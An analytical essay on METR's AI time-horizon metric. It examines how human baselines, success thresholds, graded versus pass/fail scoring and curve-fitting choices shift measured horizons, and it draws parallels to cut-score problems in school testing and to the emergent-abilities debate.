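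The essay argues that METR should compare agents with the baseliners' actual success rates, despite the weak incentives, because a fixed 50% has no known connection to what people can do. It proposes defining the horizon as the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than the baseliners. This measure is extremely sensitive to how often the baseliners fail. Claude Opus 4.5's success curve was almost as flat as the human one, so the two barely crossed, and its horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people's success rate on 16-hour tasks were 50% instead of 22%, its horizon would be 36 minutes. The essay warns against reading much into the larger number and concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

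### Objections that the lengths are too long

Witkin argues that METR's task lengths are inflated, which would make agents look more capable than they are. He objects to whom METR hired, how it paid them, and how few of them attempted each task.

METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin divides the 286 successful runs by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three per task, with many people contributing to several tasks. Leaving out the 21 tasks with estimated lengths raises the average only to almost four (own calculation). METR never calculated confidence intervals for the human times, and Witkin thinks they would be enormous. If baseliners typically differ by a factor of two, a length from four successful runs is uncertain by about 40% in either direction, and a length from one run by a factor of two (own calculation). These ranges cover only chance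 variation in who took the task, not any bias in the pool of people.

Witkin also objects to paying people by the hour when the aim is to measure how long they take. Only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so he argues that the average baseliner had a financial reason to go slowly. His argument holds if baseliners had no other work waiting. If they could start another task, they would earn the same hourly rate and have a new chance at the bonuses. METR's explanation for the failures depends on people having other tasks to move to, but they attempted only about four each on average, so some may have had few other tasks available.

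A stronger objection is that the baseliners started each task without prior context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. On real issues from METR's own repository, outside baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Witkin writes that if an expert could do a "five-hour" task in one hour, the five-hour label misleads anyone who wants to know whether an AI can replace that expert.

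METR did not give Witkin a comment before he published, but it has addressed most of these points elsewhere. On its page of current estimates, METR says the task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals know much more about their own projects. It therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The repository experiment gives some support for using outsiders' times, although it covered only a handful of issues. One issue took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outsider 93 minutes. The AIs failed to complete it in all 30 runs, so the outsider's time was the better guide to how hard it was for the AIs.

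METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note that different reasonable rules for the human times could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners. It considered consistency most important. If every task length were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Against this kind of defence, Witkin argues that the errors are unlikely to be the same for every task. An expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but may save hours on a long one. With experts as baseliners, the measured lengths of long tasks would shrink more than those of short ones, and progress would look slower. METR answers that its tasks cover a range of about 10,000 to 1 in length, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the doubling time. If the error grew steadily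 from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of five on the longest, growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be noticeably longer, by about 21%, or roughly 250 days instead of 207 (own calculation).

The biases also partly cancel out, though nobody has measured the net effect. Ignoring failed runs makes task lengths too short, while using people unfamiliar with the project makes them too long as estimates for experienced staff. In her reply to abstractapplic, METR's Megan Kinniment said METR is most confident that the trend on its tasks is exponential, less confident in the doubling time, even less in the exact horizons, and least confident in how far the results apply to real software work.

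### How one threshold moves both the pass rate and the length

Raising the success threshold can lower or raise an agent's time horizon. Fewer agent runs pass, which tends to lower it. But fewer human runs count too, and if the remaining people took longer, the evaluator assigns the task a longer length. Each agent success then counts as success on a longer task, which tends to raise the horizon.

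In an invented example, four people attempt a task and score 0.5 after 60 minutes, 0.7 after 90, 0.85 after 120 and 0.95 after 240. Agent A's scores are spread out, so its pass rate falls as the threshold rises. Agent B fails completely in half its runs and gets a nearly perfect score in the rest, so its pass rate stays at 50%.

| Success threshold | Human times that count (minutes) | Task length (minutes) | Agent A: pass rate | Agent A: implied horizon (minutes) | Agent B: pass rate | Agent B: implied horizon (minutes) |
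|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90, 120, 240 | 137 | 75% | 412 | 50% | 137 |
| 0.8 | 120, 240 | 170 | 50% | 170 | 50% | 170 |
| 0.9 | 240 | 240 | 25% | 80 | 50% | 240 |

The horizons come from the time-horizon formula with a slope of 1 and natural logarithms, which makes the horizon equal to the task length multiplied by the agent's odds of success. At a threshold of 0.6, agent A's odds are three to one and the task length is 137 minutes, so its horizon is about 412 minutes. At 0.9, its odds are one to three and the task length is 240 minutes, so its horizon is 80 minutes.

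Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts agent A's horizon to a fifth and increases agent B's by 75%. Agent A appears three times as capable as agent B at 0.6, but only a third as capable at 0.9. The pass rates alone would also show that the order changes, but not that agent B's horizon grows. It grows even though agent B has not improved, because its successes were always nearly perfect and the evaluator now sets task length by the time a person took to do equally good work.

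The horizon falls only if the agent's odds drop by a larger factor than the length grows. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the length by 1.41. An agent that starts with a 50% pass rate would have the same horizon at both thresholds if its pass rate fell to 41%. With a smaller drop, its horizon would rise. Changes in the pass rate also move the horizon more when the curve is flatter. With a slope of 0.8, agent A's horizon would fall from 542 minutes to 61.

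A real time horizon comes from many tasks, so changing the threshold on one of them would have a much smaller effect than in this example. But the example shows why the evaluator has to update the agents' threshold and the task's length together. If METR raised the threshold for agents to 0.9 but kept the length at 137 minutes, agent A's horizon would be 46 minutes instead of 80, and agent B's would stay at 137 instead of rising to 240.

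A stricter threshold can also make a task's assigned length shorter. Suppose the first person had worked for 480 minutes and scored 0.65. The length would be 188 minutes at a threshold of 0.6 but 170 minutes at 0.8, because the higher threshold excludes someone who was slow and scored low. People who pass a strict threshold may be better at the task, and better people are often faster. The same selection effect makes METR's lengths too short when many people fail.

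#### Why old runs can't simply be rescored

The example assumes that the evaluator has human scores well above and below each threshold. HCAST baselines rarely include such a range, because people tend to stop at the target. If the target was 0.8, most successful baseliners would have submitted a solution that scored only slightly higher. At a new threshold of 0.9, nearly all of them would count as failures, although many could have reached 0.9 with another hour of work. The few who still passed would have happened to overshoot the original target, perhaps because they found an unusually good solution early, and their times could be misleadingly short.

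If an evaluator lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 but kept the times people took to reach 0.8, the task would look longer than it is at the lower threshold, because those people passed 0.6 earlier. The evaluator could correct this if it had saved each person's work at regular intervals and could score the saved versions.

RE-Bench sets the threshold at the experts' mean score and fixes the task length at eight hours, so changing the threshold can change only the pass rate. If agent A had the same pass rates on a RE-Bench task, its implied horizon would be 24 hours at a 75% pass rate, 8 hours at 50% and 2 hours 40 minutes at 25%. Agent B's would be 8 hours at every threshold. A stricter threshold can therefore only lower an agent's implied horizon or leave it unchanged, even if a person would need two days to reach the new score.

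## What moving the threshold does to pass rates, gaps and trends

When an evaluator moves the success threshold, the change in an agent's pass rate depends on how many of its runs score close to the threshold. A small move barely changes the pass rate of an agent that usually scores far above or below the threshold, but a small increase can eliminate a large share of the successes of an agent that often scores just above it.

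### The pass rate as a share of the score distribution

If an agent attempted a task a very large number of times, its raw scores would form a distribution. The pass rate is the share of that distribution at or above the success threshold τ:

pass rate = P(score ≥ τ)

When an evaluator raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65, runs that scored at least 0.60 but less than 0.65 change from successes to failures, and the pass rate drops by their share of all runs. For a small increase, the drop is about the size of the increase times the density of scores at the threshold, which is the height of the distribution's curve there.

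A hypothetical agent's scores on a task follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers the agent's pass rate from 50% to 40%, because its scores are most concentrated there. Raising the threshold from 1.00 to 1.05 lowers the pass rate by only about one percentage point, from 2.3% to 1.2%, but this removes nearly half of the agent's passes.

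| Success threshold | Agent A: pass rate | Agent B: pass rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 93% | 24 |
| 0.7 | 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 1.0 | 2% | 16% | 14 |

The agents are the same in every row. A threshold of 0.5 is half a standard deviation below A's mean, and 69% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The same threshold is one and a half standard deviations below B's mean, so 93% lies above it. When two agents have equal spreads, the gap between their pass rates is largest when the threshold is halfway between their means, here at 0.7, and shrinks towards zero as the threshold moves away in either direction.

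Agent B passes 1.3 times as often as agent A at a threshold of 0.5 and seven times as often at 1.0, even though the gap in percentage points is smallest at 1.0. A company selling agent B could advertise the factor of seven while a competitor described the same result as a difference of 14 points, and both would be accurate.

#### Agents that swap places

If two agents have the same spread, the one with the higher mean passes more often at every threshold. This isn't true if their spreads differ. Suppose agent C scores lower than A on average but varies more, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 (also invented). At a threshold of 0.5, A passes 69% of its runs and C passes 50%. At 0.7, both pass 31%. At 1.0, C passes 11% and A passes 2%.

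If two agents' scores are normally distributed with different spreads, their pass rates are equal at one threshold, and their ranking reverses there. That threshold may be too extreme for the reversal to matter. If C's mean were 0 instead of 0.5, the two agents would have equal pass rates only at a threshold of 1.2, which each would reach in about one run out of 700.

*Estimating Achievement Gaps* describes a correction in which education researchers convert each pass rate into a number of standard deviations, using the inverse of the normal distribution, and subtract one result from the other. For agents A and B, this gives a gap of exactly one standard deviation in all three rows of the table. But the correction depends on the spreads, because it assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same variance. For A and C, it gives A a lead of 0.5 standard deviations at the lowest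 threshold, no lead at 0.7, and a deficit of 0.75 at 1.0.

### How steady improvement comes to look sudden

The same arithmetic applies to one agent that improves over time. As an invented example, suppose a developer releases six versions of an agent, each scoring 0.2 higher on average than the one before, while the standard deviation stays at 0.2.

| Version | Mean score | Pass rate at a threshold of 0.7 | Pass rate at a threshold of 1.0 |
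|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 31% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 69% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 93% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 99% | 84% |
| 6 | 1.4 | nearly 100% | 98% |

At a threshold of 1.0, the pass rate rises by only 2 points from version 1 to version 2. Versions 4 and 5 add 34 points each, and version 6 adds 14, leaving almost no room for improvement. Someone who saw only this column might conclude that the developer made a breakthrough around version 4 and then struggled to make further progress.

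The choice of threshold also affects whether progress appears to be speeding up. Between versions 2 and 4, the gains shrink from 38 points to 24 at a threshold of 0.7, but grow from 14 points to 34 at a threshold of 1.0.

The pass rate jumps more sharply when an agent's scores vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.05, raising the mean by 0.2 would be enough to raise the pass rate from 2% to 98%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the extreme case of a score with no spread. The score rises steadily with the logarithm of the model's scale, and the success indicator jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes the threshold.

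A pass rate over many tasks usually rises more smoothly than the result on a single task, because an agent crosses the thresholds of different tasks at different times. The same averaging smooths METR's time horizon.

When two agents improve equally, the gap between their pass rates can widen or narrow depending on the threshold. If agents A and B have mean scores 0.2 apart and each improves by 0.2, they move from rows 2 and 3 of the table to rows 3 and 4. That gap then shrinks from 38 percentage points to 24 at a threshold of 0.7, but grows from 14 points to 34 at a threshold of 1.0.

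### The evidence from school testing

Education researchers worked through these problems decades ago because US school policy relied heavily on one kind of pass rate. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 emphasized the percentage of "proficient" students, those who reach the cut score, or pass mark, on a state test. Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, used a model like the one above, in which whole score distributions shift slightly up or down. He showed that comparing percentages above a cut score and comparing percentiles can easily lead to opposite conclusions about whether a gap between two groups has grown.

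*Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) extended this argument from gaps to trends and measured the effect in real data. NAEP, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, is a test that the US government gives to samples of students in every state, with cut scores for "basic", "proficient" and "advanced". Ho calculated how the percentage of fourth-graders above each reading cut score changed from 2003 to 2005 in the first 15 states in alphabetical order. In Arizona, the change ranged from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of two, so whether the state had improved depended on the cut score. Connecticut's results fell at all three cut scores, by one to five points. Most two-year changes in school results are similarly small.

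Ho attributes the problem to the statistic, not to the tests or the data. He returned to the subject a year later in *The problem with “proficiency”*, whose title names that statistic. *Estimating Achievement Gaps* cites this article and Holland's as the work that established how gaps depend on the cut score.

Ho's 2007 alternative is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the later year is higher than a randomly chosen score from the earlier one. A value of 50% means no overall trend. This statistic needs no cut score, and it stays the same if the tester changes the scale without changing the order of the scores, for example from running times to their logarithms. For the invented agents above, B beats A in 76% of random pairs and A beats C in 59% (own calculation). But the measure is purely relative, so it can't show whether either agent's work is good enough to be useful.

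Some disagreements between tests remained when Ho stopped relying on cut scores. State tests showed more improvement than NAEP, by an average of 0.08 standard deviations across 26 states. One common explanation is that teachers prepared students specifically for the state tests, which had higher stakes for schools.

Researchers now try to reconstruct the whole distribution of scores. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min estimate each state's average and spread from the number of students in each of several score categories. They left out states that reported only two categories, because they couldn't detect a change in spread from a single cut score. They also discarded trends where a state had changed its test scale or cut scores. That left 909 of 1,428 possible trends overall, but only 17% of the possible trends from 2013 to 2015, when many states adopted new tests.

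Such changes are still common. In Kansas, the share of tenth-graders proficient in mathematics rose from 21% to 37% in a single year, and in reading from 28% to 42%, according to The Sunflower's *Kansas high schoolers continue a downward trend of college-readiness*. The state board had just approved new cut scores and a new scale. Over roughly the previous decade, the share of Kansas students who met the ACT admissions test's standard for college readiness had fallen from 32% to 18%. The state argued that the old standard was too strict, since only about a quarter of high school students met it while more than half went on to succeed in college or a career. That may justify the new cut scores, but the rise in proficiency doesn't show that students learned more.

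Illinois also lowered its cut scores in 2025, and Chalkbeat's *The Illinois state report card is out* (2026) tells readers they can't compare the new results with those from earlier years. In Pennsylvania, officials proposed new cut scores after about 900,000 students had already taken the tests. The change would have rated more of those students "advanced" for the same answers. Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania board rejected changes to state cut scores* (2026) reports that the state board voted it down nine to five, partly because members thought the process had been rushed.

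### How much information a threshold discards

Medical researchers often split a continuous measurement into two groups, such as high and normal blood pressure. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, argue against doing this in statistical analysis. Splitting a measurement at its median reduces a study's power to detect a relationship as much as discarding a third of the data would. In one study of patients with a liver disease, a model that used the exact level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood, explained 31% more of the variability than a model that used only "high" and "low".

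Altman and Royston are mainly concerned with measurements that help predict what happens to a patient, whereas an agent's score is itself the outcome. But reducing scores to passes and failures loses information in the same way, and the loss is easy to calculate for normally distributed scores with a known spread. To estimate an agent's mean score as precisely as with eight graded runs, an evaluator who records only passes and failures needs about 13 runs if the threshold is at the agent's mean, 18 if it is one standard deviation away, and 61 if it is two (own calculation).

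Losing a third of the data is therefore close to the best case. The loss is smallest when about half of an agent's runs pass, and an evaluator who uses a human threshold can't make that happen for every agent. Weak agents nearly always fail and strong ones nearly always pass, so their results show little about how weak or strong they are. At a threshold of 1.0, version 2 in the table has an 83% chance of failing all eight of its runs, which would make it indistinguishable from version 1.

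Evaluators could keep most of the information in the full score by sorting results into four or five groups. Altman and Royston say the loss can then be quite small. The four-level scale that METR's repository maintainers used would qualify.

They object most strongly to researchers who try several cut-offs and report the one with the most convincing result. Choosing a cut-off this way exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes false positives much more likely. An AI evaluator who did the same with agents A and B would choose a cut-off of 0.7 and report a gap of 38 points.

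Some clinical researchers defend thresholds fixed in advance. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026) argues that when a study has very few events, such as deaths, a model of the exact measurements may need more assumptions than the data can support. In that case, a threshold chosen for a clinical reason is a reasonable compromise. AI evaluators with six or eight runs per task also have little data, but the argument is weaker for them because comparing two agents' average scores doesn't require a complicated model.

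### The debate over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, performance stayed near zero or at chance across several model sizes and then rose sharply. This worried safety researchers in particular, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

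A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. On the BIG-Bench benchmark, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives a point only if the model's output matches the correct answer exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

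Requiring an exact match sets the success threshold at a perfect score. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50%, the whole answer is right 3% of the time. This rises to 17% when the chance is 70%, and to 59% when it is 90%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits aren't independent, but the resulting curves look like the published ones.

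*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reports tests of four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of edits needed to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers exactly right, so part of the apparent suddenness came from tests too small to tell a low pass rate from zero.

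"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" includes an experiment with image models that demonstrates the effect of success thresholds most directly. Small networks of different sizes were trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when a reconstruction counted as a success only if its error was below a cut-off, the networks appeared, for some cut-offs, to acquire the ability to reconstruct images all at once.

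#### Replies and later work

Several later studies looked for jumps that remain when the scoring is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it measured two continuous scores, the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after the model's training loss dropped below a certain level.

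*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition from different random starting points. Under exact-match scoring, the models split into good and bad clusters. They also split when scored on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, so the threshold alone did not create the clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

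*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, returns to the original evidence and disputes that the jumps disappear under the new metrics. It finds that they remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic. It also criticises the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total improvement by the size of a typical step. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the emergence score is 8.5, which is below their threshold for emergence even though the last step is 70 percentage points.

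Much of this evidence is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the published ones appear to be mirages. The later studies suggest that some abilities do appear abruptly. However, a jump in a pass rate is still not by itself evidence of a jump in the model's ability, and this narrower finding is the one that matters for success thresholds. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats the metric as the first thing to check, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

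Schaeffer and colleagues think continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, and the six versions above show why. At a threshold of 1.0, the pass rate changes little before it climbs from 2% to 50% in two releases. The mean score rises from the start, and a straight line through the first three versions' scores would predict exactly when the fourth reaches the threshold.

### When the jump is real

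A sudden rise in the pass rate may be an artefact of the threshold, with the model itself improving gradually, and still accurately reflect a jump in the model's usefulness. Some work is useful only if all of it is correct. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with one wrong digit. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job in 0.5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 61% (own calculation, assuming the steps are independent).

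*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mathematical form of a metric doesn't settle the debate, because what the metric means for actual mastery of the task also matters. By this reasoning, exact match may be the better measure of whether a model can add, even though the number of wrong digits is the better guide to when it will learn to. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and say they know of no studies of whether human judgement has thresholds.

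The medical guideline *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* says that although doctors need categories to decide whether to treat a patient, the statistical analysis doesn't need them. An evaluator could likewise analyse the graded scores and apply a threshold only when someone has to decide whether to use the agent.

This defence works only if usefulness changes at the threshold, as it does at a legal limit or a deadline. It usually doesn't change at the experts' average score. A GPU kernel that runs 1% slower than the experts' average saves nearly as much computing time as one that runs 1% faster, yet only the faster one succeeds on RE-Bench.

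## How scoring choices change the time horizon

How far a change in pass rate moves an agent's time horizon depends on the slope of its success curve. The time-horizon formula can be rearranged as

log *h* = log *t* + logit(*p*)/β

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the agent's odds of success on tasks of length *t*. The slope β divides this term, so a given change in the pass rate changes the time horizon more when the curve is flatter.

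METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on the original task set. At that slope, the odds of failure multiply by 1.8 each time task length doubles. The same slope is about 0.87 per unit of the natural logarithm of task length (own calculation).

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons, which gives the slope of its success curve, varies a lot between models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the time-horizon paper, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, METR reports a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

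| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 59 minutes | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 15 minutes | about 70 minutes |
| Slope (own calculation) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 50% horizon after a stricter threshold (own calculation) | 40 minutes | 6 hours |

The last row assumes that a stricter threshold lowers the pass rate from 50% to 40% on tasks at the model's horizon, and cuts the odds of success by the same factor on every other task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would then fall by a third and Opus 4.6's by half. The earlier example of a threshold rising from 0.60 to 0.65 showed that a drop in pass rate of this size is realistic for one task.

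### Why long tasks have so much influence

A stricter threshold would mainly affect the longer tasks in the suite, because most short tasks are scored pass or fail. Changes in the pass rate on those longer tasks tilt the curve as well as shifting it.

In an invented example, a suite contains only 15-minute tasks, which are scored pass or fail, and eight-hour tasks, which have graded scores. An agent passes 80% of its runs on the 15-minute tasks. The fitted curve goes exactly through the agent's pass rates at the two task lengths, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes whatever threshold counts as a pass on the eight-hour tasks.

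| Pass rate on the eight-hour tasks | Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 57 minutes |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 30% | 0.64 | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| 45% | 0.46 | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| 55% | 0.34 | 14 hours 23 minutes |

Going from 10% to 20% adds 28 minutes to the horizon, while going from 45% to 55% adds more than nine hours. Once the agent passes more than half of its runs on the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the suite and depends entirely on how the curve continues past them. The same threshold change can therefore affect a strong model's horizon much more than a weak model's.

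### Replacing successes with graded scores

Kwa and colleagues at METR refitted the time horizons using continuous scores instead of successes and failures. With these scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was nearly 2 hours, about twice the 59 minutes in the main result.

The two figures are not perfectly comparable because Kwa and colleagues ran their robustness checks on a slightly different version of the analysis, with different baselines and a different filter for task success. These differences may explain some of the increase.

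The change matters most on RE-Bench, where models at the time usually made some progress without reaching the human level, and binarisation scored those runs as zero. If the agent in the two-point example passed 10% of its eight-hour runs but scored 0.3 on average, continuous scoring would raise its horizon from 57 minutes to 2 hours 9 minutes, a similar jump.

Kwa and colleagues think continuous scoring gets more information out of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, since it separates agents that nearly reach the human level from agents that achieve nothing. But they also think it overstates the horizons of recent models, because an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than a 50% pass rate. With continuous scoring, an agent that got halfway to the human level on every eight-hour task would have a horizon of eight hours.

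They also expect continuous scoring to overstate how fast horizons grow, because longer tasks more often have graded scores and partial credit on those tasks goes mainly to newer models. GPT-3 scores zero, so it gains nothing. Continuous scoring therefore raises the newest horizons but not the oldest, which makes the trend steeper.

This result applies to models that usually fall short of the threshold. A model that usually passes gains little from partial credit and may even score lower. For example, if it always scores 0.8 on a task with a threshold of 0.7, binary scoring gives each run a 1, while continuous scoring gives it 0.8. Opus 4.6 passes nearly all of its RE-Bench runs, so continuous scoring might leave its horizon unchanged or lower it, depending on what result earns a score of 1.

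### How much a few RE-Bench tasks can matter

By early 2026, RE-Bench was raising the best model's time horizon instead of lowering it. METR noticed this while checking whether public tasks distorted its results. Task descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, including all five from RE-Bench, so developers could have trained models on them, even by accident.

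METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

To find the reason, METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass.

| Public task | Suite | Opus 4.5 pass rate | Opus 4.6 pass rate |
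|---|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Build a system that solves programming problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger training run from small ones | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a corrupted language model | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Work out a hidden function (symbolic regression) | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Answer a research question from local files | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

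On the four RE-Bench tasks, the average pass rate rose from 25% to 97% (own calculation). METR attributes almost all of the difference between the models on public tasks to RE-Bench.

The successes appear to be legitimate. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model does particularly well on other tasks that involve optimising a result, too. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

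Repeated runs do little to solve this problem, because an agent's runs on the same task usually have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of runs by one AI on one task were all successes or all failures. METR's formula would imply about 60% if the runs were independent. An evaluator therefore learns more from adding a new long task than from rerunning an existing one.

#### Removing a task and raising its threshold

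METR's comparison removes the RE-Bench tasks from the suite and leaves every success threshold unchanged, so Opus 4.6 gets neither credit for passing those tasks nor a penalty for failing them. If the threshold had been so high that all of its RE-Bench runs failed, its horizon would probably have been less than 7 hours 11 minutes, because the failures would have counted against it.

A smaller increase in the thresholds might have had no effect. METR's note gives pass rates but no raw scores, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.6 scored barely or far above the experts' mean scores.

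By a rough calculation, the choice of human threshold on five tasks could plausibly change the time horizon by several hours. On the two fitted curves, the drop to 7 hours 11 minutes corresponds to a fall in Opus 4.6's predicted success rate on an eight-hour task from 56% to 48% (own calculation). RE-Bench supplies 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If stricter thresholds halved the model's pass rate on those five, its average pass rate on the 31 tasks would also fall by about eight percentage points, ignoring METR's weights.

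Estimates for earlier models also relied on few tasks, at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR's data had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0% success rate on tasks of two to four hours came from six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

### Comparison with other choices in the analysis

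In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR estimated how far other choices move the horizons of recent models.

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Not given separately |
| Different shape for the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
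| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower (plausible range 0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (plausible range 0–50%) |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower | Smaller effect |
| Correcting the regularisation mistake | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Not weighting by task family, or dropping SWAA | Less than 10% | Less than 10% |

Switching to continuous scoring roughly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, which is about as large an effect as the choice of tasks often has. But this result comes from only one model, which is much weaker than those in the table.

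METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The suite has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the mix of task types at each length affects the success rates there. For example, a suite with more eight-hour optimisation tasks would have favoured Opus 4.6.

#### Failures on easy tasks

The shape of the curve matters because strong models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. METR's formula gives such a model a success probability close to 100% on very short tasks. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success reduces the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50% (own calculation). These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon.

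To show how scoring choices affect the time horizon, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

Stricter thresholds on short tasks could therefore raise an agent's measured time horizon instead of lowering it. In the two-point example, one agent passes 55% of its eight-hour runs. If its pass rate on the 15-minute tasks fell from 80% to 70%, its 50% horizon would rise from about 14 hours to 23. This happens only when the horizon is close to or beyond the length of the longest tasks. Of the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower 50% horizon after the change to its short-task results.

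METR tried 11 other ways to fit the success rates, including curves that allow more failures on easy tasks and a simple rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. When METR tested each method on task families left out of the fit, the usual logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted the results best.

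A shared slope would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes (own calculation from METR's figures). It would also make the horizon less sensitive to scoring. If the pass rate fell from 50% to 40% as described at the start of this section, the horizon would shrink by 38% instead of by half.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly included a regularisation penalty on large slope values, which made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones.

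#### Noise in the task lengths

METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates it uses for other tasks are within a factor of four. The longest task times are particularly likely to be overestimates, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. When a task's time is overestimated, a model that completes the task gets credit for more work than it did.

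In one of two corrections, METR capped every task length at eight hours, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so METR concludes that the long horizons do not result from badly overestimating the length of long tasks.

For the other correction, METR added random errors of different sizes to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed as the errors grew, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, a reduction of 36%. But the method is very uncertain. When METR added as much error as it thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon stayed the same in some simulations and more than doubled in others.

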